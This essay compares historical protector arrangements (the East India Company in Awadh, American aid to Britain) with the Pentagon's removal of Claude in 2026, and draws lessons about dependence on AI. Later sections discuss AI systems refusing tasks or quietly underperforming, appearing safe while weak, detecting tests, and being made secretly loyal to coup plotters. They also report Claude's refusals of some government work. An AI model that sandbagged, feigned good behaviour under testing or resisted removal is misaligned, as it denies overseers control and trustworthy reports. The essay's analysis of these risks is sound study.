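With Company brigades guarding the frontier, Asaf-ud-Daula dispersed his own troops among his revenue collectors. The collectors were supposed to maintain them out of the taxes, but many employed fewer men than they claimed for and kept the difference. In 1798, when Awadh feared an Afghan invasion, battalions that had 500 men on paper were found to have no more than 300, and many of the soldiers were in their seventies and lived at home.

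Neglect was only part of the cause. In 1784 the nawab's ministers had drawn up a plan to defend Awadh with a line of forts, their own troops and a single Company brigade. Awadh still had four battalions under an English captain, with 3,000 men and nine guns, which cost 25,000 rupees a month. The second Company brigade cost 145,000 a month. If the Company's two brigades were about equal in size, a Company soldier cost the nawab roughly three times as much as one of his own trained men.

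Hastings approved the plan, but his successor, John Macpherson, rejected it and insisted that the nawab disband the four battalions. Macpherson argued that the Company had to defend Awadh or risk losing its own provinces, and so could not rely on the nawab's army. Cornwallis later refused to withdraw the second brigade because the nawab's troops were too weak to replace it, and he advised the nawab to disband more of them to save money.

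Macpherson's reasoning implied that the Company would defend Awadh in its own interest, whatever the nawab paid, so a threat to withdraw the troops should have had little effect. The nawab had more to fear from the troops if they stayed, because the Company commanded them. Whenever he wanted to use them, he had to apply to the Resident, the Company's representative at his court, who could refuse. Residents also sent Calcutta reports on the nawab's accounts, debts and drinking, and on the loyalty of his officials.

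The Company also had a replacement for Asaf-ud-Daula in his brother Sa'adat Ali, who had for years received an allowance from him through the Company. When Asaf-ud-Daula died in September 1797, his reputed son succeeded him, but the governor-general, John Shore, deposed the son after four months and installed Sa'adat Ali. The new nawab agreed to a subsidy of 7.6 million rupees a year and paid another 1.2 million towards the cost of putting him on the throne.

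### A nawab who paid

Basu attributes much of Awadh's decline to its despotic government, in which the people had no share. The habits of its nawab, Asaf-ud-Daula, support this view. He kept 1,200 elephants and 3,000 saddle horses that he never rode, bought clocks and mirrors at absurd prices, and borrowed at up to 4 per cent a month. Basu adds that Asaf-ud-Daula's reign would have been shorter without the Company's protection. A neighbour or a rebellious official would probably have removed him, so the alliance weakened the pressure on him to govern well.

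If extravagance had been the main problem, a careful successor should have been able to keep his state. Sa'adat Ali was careful to the point of miserliness. He stopped drawing on the public treasury for himself, ended the sale of military commands and began paying his soldiers regularly. By January 1799 he had cleared his arrears to the Company, and from then until 1801 he was never more than a month behind.

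Sa'adat Ali, the nawab of Awadh, lost half his territory to the Company. The new governor-general, Richard Wellesley, wanted Company troops to replace the nawab's army, citing the danger of an Afghan invasion. The treaty of 1798 obliged the nawab to pay for more troops if they became "necessary", without stating who would decide. Wellesley argued that only the Company could decide, because it had the duty of defending Awadh. Sa'adat Ali answered that the clause covered only temporary emergencies and that another article guaranteed his authority over his own troops. He wrote that if the English spread their soldiers across the country, his officials would conclude that the English did not trust him, and the officials would stop obeying him.

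In November 1799 the nawab of Awadh offered to abdicate in favour of a son. Wellesley sent him a treaty that would give the government of Awadh to the Company instead, and the nawab withdrew his offer. The first new regiments marched in early in 1800 without his agreement. When he kept objecting, Wellesley told the Resident to give the nawab an hour to comply. By March the nawab was paying for the new troops and dismissing his own.

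The full force would cost him more than 5 million rupees a year on top of the 7.6 million. He ran into financial trouble again and refused to abdicate, and the Company then demanded territory. He gave in on 10 November 1801 and signed a treaty that the article *Kingdom of Awadh* lists as one for "the cession of Territory in commutation of Subsidy". The ceded land included Rohilkhand, which his father had hired the Company to conquer.

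Sa'adat Ali had nearly paid off his arrears when Wellesley increased the amount of help he had to buy, so the usual account, in which arrears lead to the loss of land, needs correcting for Awadh. The Company had also sought land well before that. In 1795 Shore wanted the revenues of two regions assigned to it as security, but Asaf-ud-Daula gave him no encouragement. By 1801, however, the nawab had hardly any army left, and the Company claimed the right to decide how much protection he needed. Each concession had made the next one harder to refuse, as in Fearon's game about territory.

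### Other explanations for the Company's rise

The decline of the Mughal empire explains why so many rulers needed protection, but not why the Company outdid the others selling it. Chance was part of the reason. The Marathas lost a major battle to an Afghan-led coalition at Panipat in 1761, and the Afghan army then had to leave Delhi. Two of the Company's main competitors in the north were therefore weaker by the time it took over Bengal's revenues.

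Better weapons and training seem to explain less of the Company's success than one might expect. Roy points out that Indian rulers hired many European officers and that the Company's own soldiers were mainly Indian. The sea gave the Company a clearer advantage. Its three bases were far apart. *Why Did the EIC Win in India*, a Brown Pundits blog article, notes that the Company could ship troops between them and that no single Indian state bordered all three. Mir Qasim could threaten Calcutta but could not reach Madras or Bombay. Sea power would have helped the Company survive defeats even if no Indian ruler had hired it.

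Finance is the strongest rival explanation. British India's revenue rose from £3 million in 1764 to about £8 million around 1800, while the combined revenue of the Indian states fell from £38 million in 1707 to between £14 million and £21 million. Bengal yielded about £52 per square mile in 1795, compared with £14 in what remained of Mysore in 1799. But the Company obtained Bengal's revenue by helping rulers and then defeating them, and it raised 90 per cent of its war finance in India. Its wealth was therefore partly a result of the process it is supposed to explain.

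Roy also emphasises institutions. Indian rulers kept their wars going by granting revenue and privileges to their commanders, and lost power to them as the wars continued. The Company offered landlords property rights they could sell, in return for obedience, and kept military command for itself. So an Indian ruler who refused foreign help could still become dependent on his own commanders.

### Those who joined and those who refused

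Some rulers benefited from the Company for a long time. The Nizam of Hyderabad was the only major power it never fought, and his dynasty lasted until 1948. No one successfully invaded Awadh after 1765, and in 1794 the Company again fought the Rohillas for its nawab. More than 350 of the Company's men were killed, while the nawab received 322,000 gold coins and land worth 700,000 rupees a year. He used part of the treasure to pay his arrears to the Company.

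Historians have usually attributed Indian rulers' support for the Company to short-sightedness. Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, studied the negotiations before the Company's war with Mysore in 1790 and concluded that its allies were not myopic. In 1784 the British parliament had passed Pitt's India Act, which limited the Company's freedom to start wars. In *Commitment and Conquest* (2009), they argue that the Company's military strength alone might have united Indian rulers against it. The rulers did not unite because they could rely on the Company's promises more than on one another's. In a 2010 version of the paper, they call this credibility imperfect but essential.

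Awadh's experience fits this description, including the word "imperfect". Cornwallis promised in 1787 not to interfere in its internal government, and the Company kept to his financial settlement for ten years. Then war with France strained the Company's finances, its directors in London asked for more money, and Wellesley arrived with larger plans. An outside authority had solved the commitment problem for a while, but the nawabs had no say in what it did next.

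Haidar Ali and his son Tipu Sultan instead built up Mysore's own army and administration, and its revenue rose from about £800,000 in 1770 to £2.8 million in 1792. The Company, the Nizam and the Marathas fought Tipu together. He died in the final defeat of 1799, and the kingdom that the victors restored to Mysore's old dynasty had a revenue of only about £400,000. According to WordDisk's *Subsidiary alliances*, Tipu had declined to enter such an alliance. Sa'adat Ali fared better than Tipu, since he kept his throne and half his state.

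By this comparison, accepting the Company's help looks sensible for each ruler considered alone. But the rulers who had accepted it helped the Company defeat Tipu. The Nizam and the Marathas fought beside the Company, and the nawab of Awadh, who was already paying for two of its brigades, lent it 1.2 million rupees in 1791 for the war against Mysore.

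## American aid to Britain, 1940 to 1956

After France fell in June 1940, Britain went on fighting Germany without another major ally, and it could get enough ships, aircraft and dollars only from the United States. The two countries won the war together, but Britain came out of it bankrupt while the United States became a superpower. Britain lost some of its freedom of action afterwards, but far less than the Tlaxcalans or the nawabs of Awadh had lost to their helpers. This suggests that a helper's larger gain is not dangerous in itself.

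### What the United States acquired

In September 1940 the United States gave Britain fifty old destroyers and gained the right to build naval and air bases on British territory from Newfoundland to British Guiana. The leases ran for 99 years, rent-free except for compensation to private landowners, according to the treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1940). In *Message of President Roosevelt to the Congress*, Roosevelt (1940) described the bases in Newfoundland and Bermuda as gifts and the others as payment for the destroyers. According to an official US Army history hosted on ibiblio, the army wanted Atlantic bases to defend the Western Hemisphere, and the deal gave it the military benefits of taking over European colonies without most of the burdens.

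The destroyers were already past their normal service life, while the leases would last until 2039. But bases such as the airfield in Trinidad were an ocean away from London and gave Washington no hold over the British cabinet. The Company's brigades, by contrast, were in Awadh itself, where they stood between the nawab and his own tax collectors.

Britain also gave the United States some of its best technical secrets. According to Imperial College London's *The Tizard Mission*, the scientist Henry Tizard led a mission across the Atlantic in 1940 with blueprints and prototypes, hoping to exchange them for help with the war. The most important item was the cavity magnetron, which produces powerful, very short radio waves and made it possible to fit better radar into aircraft. *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron* (Redhead, 2001) quotes the official American historian of wartime science,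 who called the magnetron "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores". According to MIT News, the mission also helped turn the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into a major federally funded research university.

Britain could never take this information back, but it could still use it. In sharing it, Britain gave up a lead that it lacked the factories to exploit. According to the Science Museum, American factories were mass-producing the magnetron by early 1941, and both British and American aircraft carried the new radar.

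Atomic research left Britain in a weaker position. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes the agreements between the two governments. At Quebec in August 1943, Churchill accepted that the American president would decide what share of any industrial or commercial benefits was fair to Britain. The two countries would fully exchange scientific research, but would share information about building and running large plants only as the war required. Britain gave up its atomic projects at home during the war, so when the war ended, the plants and the people who knew how to run them were in North America. Churchill did obtain a promise at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it.

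The largest aid program was Lend-Lease, under which the United States supplied its allies from March 1941 without requiring immediate payment. By the end of May 1942, aid to all recipients had reached $4.5 billion, more than $1.9 billion of it in the last three months, according to the US government's *Fifth Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* (1942).

The United States attached a trade condition to its aid. In Article 7 of the master agreement (FCDO, 1942), the two governments agreed to work towards "the elimination of all forms of discriminatory treatment in international commerce". This seemed to threaten imperial preference, the special trading terms among countries of the British Empire. According to EBSCO, Roosevelt assured Churchill that the article was not meant to abolish imperial preference, and Churchill reassured his cabinet. Britain accepted the written obligation partly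 because of this private assurance, but Roosevelt had died by the time the question came up again.

### The loan of 1945

The United States cut off Lend-Lease abruptly after Japan surrendered in August 1945. According to a British official history on ibiblio, planners had divided the move from war to peace into stages and had always assumed some overlap. Britain's new Labour government had to pay for food for the colonies, coal for liberated Europe and the administration of part of Germany, along with an expensive programme at home. It sent the economist John Maynard Keynes to Washington to ask for money.

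Britain's wartime sacrifices had very little effect on the terms of its American loan. British officials hoped for $5 billion to $6 billion as a grant or an interest-free loan, according to a Federal Reserve memorandum held by the St. Louis Fed. They got $3.75 billion at 2 per cent interest, repayable in fifty annual instalments from 1951. Keynes regarded a grant as justice for Britain's sacrifices, but he later told the House of Lords that the Americans were interested "not in our wounds... but in our convalescence".

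The loan also came with demands. Britain agreed to dissolve the sterling area, a group of countries that held much of their reserves in pounds, within a year of the agreement taking effect. It also had to let these countries convert the pounds they earned from current trade into other currencies. *What's the Context* (2020), an account by UK government historians, adds that the Americans required Britain to abandon imperial preference and asked for longer leases on military bases and favourable access to air routes and telecommunications. In Fearon's game, territory gained in one round similarly helps a state ask for more in the next.

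Britain had some bargaining power in these talks. The American negotiators first wanted convertibility to begin in June 1946, then accepted the end of that year, and settled for one year after the agreement came into force, according to papers published by the US State Department (1945). Some ministers wanted to refuse the loan and wait for a better offer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, persuaded the cabinet to accept it, mainly because he wanted to keep close ties with the United States.

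The demands also proved less binding than they looked. According to *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century* (Boughton 2001), the sterling area was still a preferential trade zone in 1956, ten years after Britain had promised to dissolve it, and the pound did not become fully convertible externally until 1958.

### The end of atomic cooperation

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, thought this entitled Britain to American help with the plutonium reactors it planned to build. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science. American officials also worried about putting such reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

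Congress settled the dispute with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It took effect on 1 January 1947 and ended nuclear cooperation with other countries. According to the UK Defence Journal, the American government found its own copy of the Hyde Park agreement only years later, and McMahon apologised to Churchill in the early 1950s. Roosevelt may have meant to keep his promise, but he made it in secret, and the legislators who could overturn it did not know about it.

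Britain's one useful source of leverage was uranium ore. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new ore equally, so it piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Arneson lists obtaining this stockpile among Washington's reasons for reopening talks in late 1947. Under the arrangement of January 1948, the United States received most of the available ore and resumed exchanging information in nine areas. It still shared less information than Britain wanted because the Act remained in force, and by then Britain had given up most of the ore that had given it leverage.

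### Suez

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a plan agreed with Britain and France, which began their own attack two days later. The United States opposed the operation and won overwhelming support at the United Nations for a ceasefire and withdrawal.

Britain's weak point was the pound. The Bank of England sold dollars to hold the exchange rate at $2.80, and it believed that investors would expect a devaluation if its reserves fell below $2 billion. Holders of pounds were selling them even though British trade was in surplus. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, saw the danger before British forces attacked. The Spectator (1996) reports that he told the cabinet on 30 October that Britain must avoid alienating the American government "any more than was absolutely necessary".

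On 6 November the cabinet agreed to a ceasefire. *‘We can furnish a lot of fig leaves’* (Renwick, 1996) reports that Anthony Eden, the prime minister, told his French counterpart that Britain could not withstand American pressure on the pound. Macmillan expected American support to follow the ceasefire, but Washington was also insisting on withdrawal.

Oil gave the Americans a second means of pressure. The fighting had blocked the canal and put a major pipeline out of action, and Europe had about two weeks' supply of crude oil. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records the debate in Washington on 8 November. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, wanted to hold back an emergency plan for supplying Europe until Britain and France complied with the United Nations. President Eisenhower decided to consider the plan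 only once there was a ceasefire and a UN force was operating in Egypt. He wanted to put pressure on Britain, but he also feared that if the United States appeared to rescue the attackers, Arab governments might stop selling oil to the West.

Macmillan meanwhile sought dollars, and on 16 November he told the American ambassador that about $1 billion would get Britain through the crisis, according to *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (Aldrich, 1956). He hoped to borrow $600 million against the British Treasury's American securities and draw the rest from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Six days later he warned Humphrey that an economic disaster would be "a major victory for the communists", in a message reproduced in The National Archives' *Suez and the United States*. Humphrey answered that the United States would help when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying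 the United Nations".

Macmillan had to publish the November reserve figures on 4 December. They would show a loss of $279 million, about an eighth of the total, leaving $1.9 billion, according to Time. On 3 December the British government announced that it would withdraw its troops. The same day, Humphrey dropped his objections to a large rescue and proposed that Britain draw $561 million from the IMF at once, with another $739 million on call. Macmillan now had more from the IMF alone than he had hoped in November to raise from both sources. In March 1957 the government told Parliament that it could also postpone up to seven annual payments on its postwar loans (Hansard, 1957).

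American leverage over Britain during the Suez crisis came from Britain's need for new help, and only partly from the help the United States had already given. Payments on the American and Canadian loans came to $175 million a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and they fell due at a bad moment. But even without war debts, Britain would have been threatened by a run on the pound as long as it tried to defend the exchange rate with scarce dollars. The bases and the magnetron appear to have played no part. The American economy would have been much larger than Britain's by 1956 without any wartime bargain.

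### Was it a good bargain?

Britain did very well in absolute terms. It had faced defeat, or peace on Hitler's terms, but survived as a self-governing country. In July 1945, while American aid was still arriving, British voters elected a socialist government that American negotiators distrusted. Washington drove a hard bargain with that government but did not replace it, whereas the East India Company deposed nawabs who displeased it. Lieshout's objection to Grieco's formula applies here, because refusing American help would not have preserved Britain's 1939 position.

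A realist can reply that the United States used its advantage when the two countries' interests diverged. It stopped supplying Britain once Japan was beaten, kept the knowledge of how to build atomic plants to itself once it no longer needed British scientists, and forced Britain to abandon a military operation that the cabinet thought vital. By 1956 Britain could not fight a medium-sized war against American wishes. Even if a British minister had predicted all this in 1940, turning down the destroyers would have been a mistake.

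The concern about relative gains therefore predicted fairly well that the United States would use its new strength, but gave little indication of how far it would go. Although severe, American pressure in 1956 had a specific aim and ended when Britain complied.

### Why the loss stayed limited

After Germany's defeat, the Soviet threat gave the United States a reason to keep Britain strong. *Down But Not Out*, a thesis on Britain after Suez, finds that this threat and the importance of Middle Eastern oil kept the two governments working together despite their quarrel. Washington still coerced Britain, and Macmillan's warnings about communism failed to move Humphrey. But the Soviet threat made a ruined Britain a bad outcome for Washington, which helps explain why the rescue was so generous once it came.

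A faction could count on similar protection from an AI only if the next threat also endangered the AI and the faction was useful against that threat. Both conditions may well hold for a company that supplies AI, for example if a hostile government would seize its business. But the AI system itself would lose little from the faction's fall if its goals concerned something the faction's enemies would leave alone, or if copies of it could run equally well under their control.

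Shared institutions helped Britain less directly than one might expect. Macmillan had counted on the IMF's apolitical tradition, but a large loan depended on American support, so the United States applied pressure through the Fund. But the UN resolution specified exactly what Britain had to do, and the Fund could provide money quickly afterwards. British and American officials also stayed in contact despite the McMahon Act. Ball (2009), in *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain*, argues that the high politics of the period make sense only in light of ties between the two militaries, especially their air forces. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, Congress later amended the Act, and the two countries resumed exchanging classified information on weapon design under a 1958 agreement.

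Courts and regulators can play this role between a customer and an AI company. They protect the customer less well if they come to depend on the company as much as the IMF depended on the United States. The problem is harder with an AI system whose aims are in doubt, because people have to enforce the rules against the system itself. If officials come to rely on that same system to investigate breaches and draft their decisions, their institution has no independent means of restraining it.

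American intentions were fairly clear in broad outline. Washington wanted open trade, control of atomic weapons and, in 1956, British troops out of Egypt. Congress argued about much of this in public, and Britain had long experience of dealing with American governments, but British leaders still misread them repeatedly. Attlee and Truman attached different meanings to the same phrase, and Macmillan thought a ceasefire would be enough to satisfy Washington. Britain could recover from these mistakes because American demands were limited.

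This protection is the least likely to carry over to an AI. Its assurances might reflect what its developers trained it to say, and good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will act once it is strong, especially if it can detect tests. Even an honest assurance may not last. Developers replace their models often, and a new model might have no record of the previous one's promises or might not accept them, much as Congress knew nothing of the Hyde Park agreement. Better methods for examining a model's internal workings could make its aims clearer, but the faction would need reliable results before it became dependent on the AI.

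Powell argued that a partner's gains matter less when using them in a fight would do serious harm, and nobody in Washington considered fighting Britain. But the United States could withhold help. It only had to wait while others sold pounds, and waiting did its own interests so little harm that it could do so for a month. Going much further would have harmed them more. At the meeting of 8 November, Herbert Hoover Jr., the acting secretary of state, warned that severe oil rationing would turn Europeans against the United States, and a collapse of sterling would have damaged an ally that Washington still needed.

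An AI system could also easily withhold help, either by refusing tasks or by quietly doing them badly. How far it would push the faction depends on what it would lose if the faction collapsed. In Mohseni's model, that depends on how much the AI still needs people. The uranium dispute suggests that the kind of need matters too. Britain's stockpile of ore brought the Americans back to negotiate, but it gave Britain less leverage once most of it had been handed over. A faction that supplies electricity or replacement chips every month has something to withhold for as long as the AI cannot get them elsewhere.

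## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, 2025 to 2026

The United States was the helper in 1940, but by 2026 its own military depended on a helper. American forces used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in a war against Iran while the Pentagon's leaders were trying to get rid of it. The faction here is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and the rival is Iran. The helper could be either Anthropic or Claude, and the department complained about both.

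### From the contract to the removal order

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the D.C. Circuit order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. According to a Reuters report in Military Times, Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and officials who knew the system described its adoption as strong.

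Much of this use was through the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir operates. Analysts rely on Maven to find and organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Claude and other language models then worked on the data, for example to identify possible targets, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reprinted as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Officials often used the system to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

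Talks over the terms of use broke down in the winter. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He gave his department six months to phase Claude out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

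News reports date the designation anywhere from February to 5 March because it happened in steps. After his announcement, Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The department notified Anthropic on 4 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 5 March, the department publicly stated that the designation took effect immediately (Fortune, 2026).

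The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Her memo, published in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, was dated 6 March, so the deadline was 2 September. The memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

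### What each side asked the other to trust

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, argued that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the uses that worried Anthropic. He added that people had to trust the armed forces to some degree, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He later said Anthropic's restrictions also kept the military and its contractors from using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. In a post that MeriTalk reported in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the constitutional argument that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, and that a technology company should have no share in it.

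Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS News that crossing the company's two lines would be contrary to American values. In its lawsuits, Anthropic accused the government of punishing it for protected speech.

Both sides had a reasonable fear. A commander does not want to discover during an operation that a supplier objects to it, and a company that agrees to "all lawful purposes" has to accept whatever a later administration decides is lawful. Each side was asking the other to rely on a promise about its future behaviour that it could not fully guarantee. Powell described the same commitment problem between states. Anthropic wanted part of the department's promise written into a contract, while the department did not want to depend on a supplier that could break its own promise.

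### How hard Claude was to replace

The best early evidence on dependence is the Reuters report from about two weeks after the designation. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. One person familiar with the matter said Palantir would have to find another model and rebuild parts of its software. Some staff had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude used to do. Developers who switched would lose the agents they had made to sift data.

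Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Davies had also reserved the right to exempt mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations, if they had no viable alternative and the unit submitted a plan to limit the risk.

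Meanwhile the war made Claude more useful. A source told CBS News that the military mainly used it to sift and summarise intelligence reports faster than human analysts could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, estimated that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. His estimate covers AI-assisted targeting in general, so we can't tell from it how much Claude contributed.

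The department was more confident that it could manage the change. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that starting the transition would take more than a month, but that work on installing other models was under way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI already had defence contracts, and xAI had just become the second company approved for classified settings. Within days of the ban, an investor told CNBC that ten defence companies in his fund had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

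By September, Michael was describing the change as a success. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his view that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Both accounts may be accurate, since the replacement models had improved in the meantime, but Michael also had an obvious interest in praising his own policy.

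The accounts of how far the removal had gone do not fit together well.

| Date in 2026 | Days since 27 February | State of the removal | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 18 | More than a month needed to start the transition | Stanley |
| 8 June | 101 | Replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI in testing | Tech Times |
| 10 September | 195 | About 90 per cent complete; Maven moved "months ago" | Michael |
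| Late September | about 213 | Claude still in use for analysis and operations against Iran | The BBC's sources |
| 5 October | 220 | All use ended | The department |
| 20 November | 266 | No use for "war activities" or supply-chain work | Michael |

The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The department gave the BBC its October statement in answer to a question, after several people said in interviews that Claude was still in wide use. It gave the same statement to the trade publication MeriTalk, which published *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

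Michael's claim about Maven is hard to reconcile with the BBC's sources, who described Claude as part of the platform. He may have meant that Palantir had moved the main workflows, while other offices kept using Claude directly. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his November answer, which was narrower than the department's October statement. When asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he listed the kinds of work it was not using Claude for. So the department had probably ended Claude's military role by early October, but it is less certain that every other use had stopped.

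### Removal time as a measure of dependence

Removal time is a rough measure of a faction's dependence, because it indicates how long the faction would have to work without a full substitute. If replacements took over Claude's work at an even pace, a sudden cut-off would lose the department as much work as Claude does in about half the removal time. The department's own dates suggest that removal takes seven months, so the loss would be three and a half months of Claude's output. On Saunders's estimate, the loss would be six to nine months of output.

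Anthropic never imposed such a cut-off. The department required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, which Anthropic argued in court was hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger to national security. According to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Amodei said in March that the two sides had discussed how the Pentagon might stop using Claude, but Michael denied that they were actively negotiating. The military therefore replaced Claude while it was still working. Losing it on the first day of the war would have been much worse, and an average over seven months doesn't show how much the first few weeks could matter.

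The seven months could overstate or understate the time needed in another case. Staff who expected a settlement had reason to stall, and they might have moved faster if the service had stopped. But the department began with three other suppliers under contract and an order from the top, which few customers would have. It could also declare that it had stopped using Claude before the replacements did everything Claude had done. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay proved such systems were not "just plug and play".

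The dependence had grown quickly. The order to remove Claude came only about seven months after the contract was announced, so getting out took roughly as long as the contract had been running. The growth looks slower if counted from the first military use in 2024. The Pentagon did get rid of a helper it no longer wanted, which the nawabs of Awadh could not do. It controlled its own networks, could choose among other suppliers, and had legal power over Anthropic. A small state that bought its military AI from a foreign company might have none of these advantages.

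### Leverage and refusals

Anthropic had leverage because it was hard to replace. That kept Claude in use well into the war, but it did not win the company the contract terms it wanted. The department also had leverage, since a designation threatens a company's business with every defence contractor. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

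Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers. When it listed its shares in November, CNBC put its value at almost $2 trillion, and the Pentagon contract had been worth one ten-thousandth of that. Both Anthropic and the Pentagon could tolerate having no deal, and both chose that outcome. A supplier that depended on military contracts would probably have given in.

The department also complained about how Claude itself behaved. It had relied on two statutes, so the case reached two courts. One of them, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington, considered evidence that the model had refused work. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Separately, Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms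 of use. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations.

The judges thought this fear reasonable. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could, after deployment, manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of the model. But the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

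A trained refusal can stop work that the company would have allowed, because the model can refuse a request that no one at the company has considered. More testing and retraining can reduce that risk, and Anthropic did resolve the refusals that the government cited. Testing and retraining would not help if the company itself decided to withhold its service, but a company that objects to an operation can negotiate or change its mind.

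There is no evidence in this case that Claude had a goal of its own. Its developer trains it to decline some requests, which is enough to explain the reported refusals. The removal dragged on because Pentagon staff liked the tool, had built their work around it and hoped to keep it, not because of anything Claude is reported to have done. An AI system that did want to keep its access would benefit from users like these even if it did nothing to encourage them.

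Some of the resistance came from higher in the government. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was divided over the company in early September. By early October, Trump had met Amodei twice in a week at the White House and praised him in public. Milner's point that international theories neglect domestic politics applies here, since the Pentagon's leaders wanted to remove Claude but others in the government did not.

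### The litigation

Judge Rita Lin in California first blocked the wider ban while the case proceeded. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic, finding that the department had violated the First Amendment and had designated the company partly to make a public example of it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

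The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. In April it had declined to suspend the other designation, weighing the limited financial harm to one company against judges' interference with the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld that designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. The majority did not find that Anthropic had acted in bad faith, but held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a risk even where the supplier means no harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the act required malicious intent.

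On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed in support (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it, and that other developers would now hesitate to build in safeguards. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk on television.

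### Several suppliers

Michael said in September that, whatever one thought of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because any one supplier might fall behind its competitors. The research organisation Forethought had recommended several independent suppliers for a different reason in its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. People who seize power by force have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. Forethought's researchers worried that AI could do that work instead, and that a small group might control the AI or secretly make it loyal to them. If a government buys from several companies, such a group gains less power from one compromised supplier.

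Having several suppliers makes the withdrawal of one less damaging. If four companies each did a quarter of the work, and each could take over from the others, losing one would reduce output by at most a quarter until the rest caught up. The department reached a position like this only after going through much of the transition. To stay there, it has to keep several systems certified and staff trained on all of them, which costs money even when nothing goes wrong.

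The suppliers are also less independent than they appear. By September, Maven's users could choose between ChatGPT and Grok, but they reached both through Palantir's platform. Reuters put the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts at more than $1 billion, over five times the value of Anthropic's contract. Swapping the models inside Maven does not reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir, and may increase it if Palantir is the one that knows how to make the swap.

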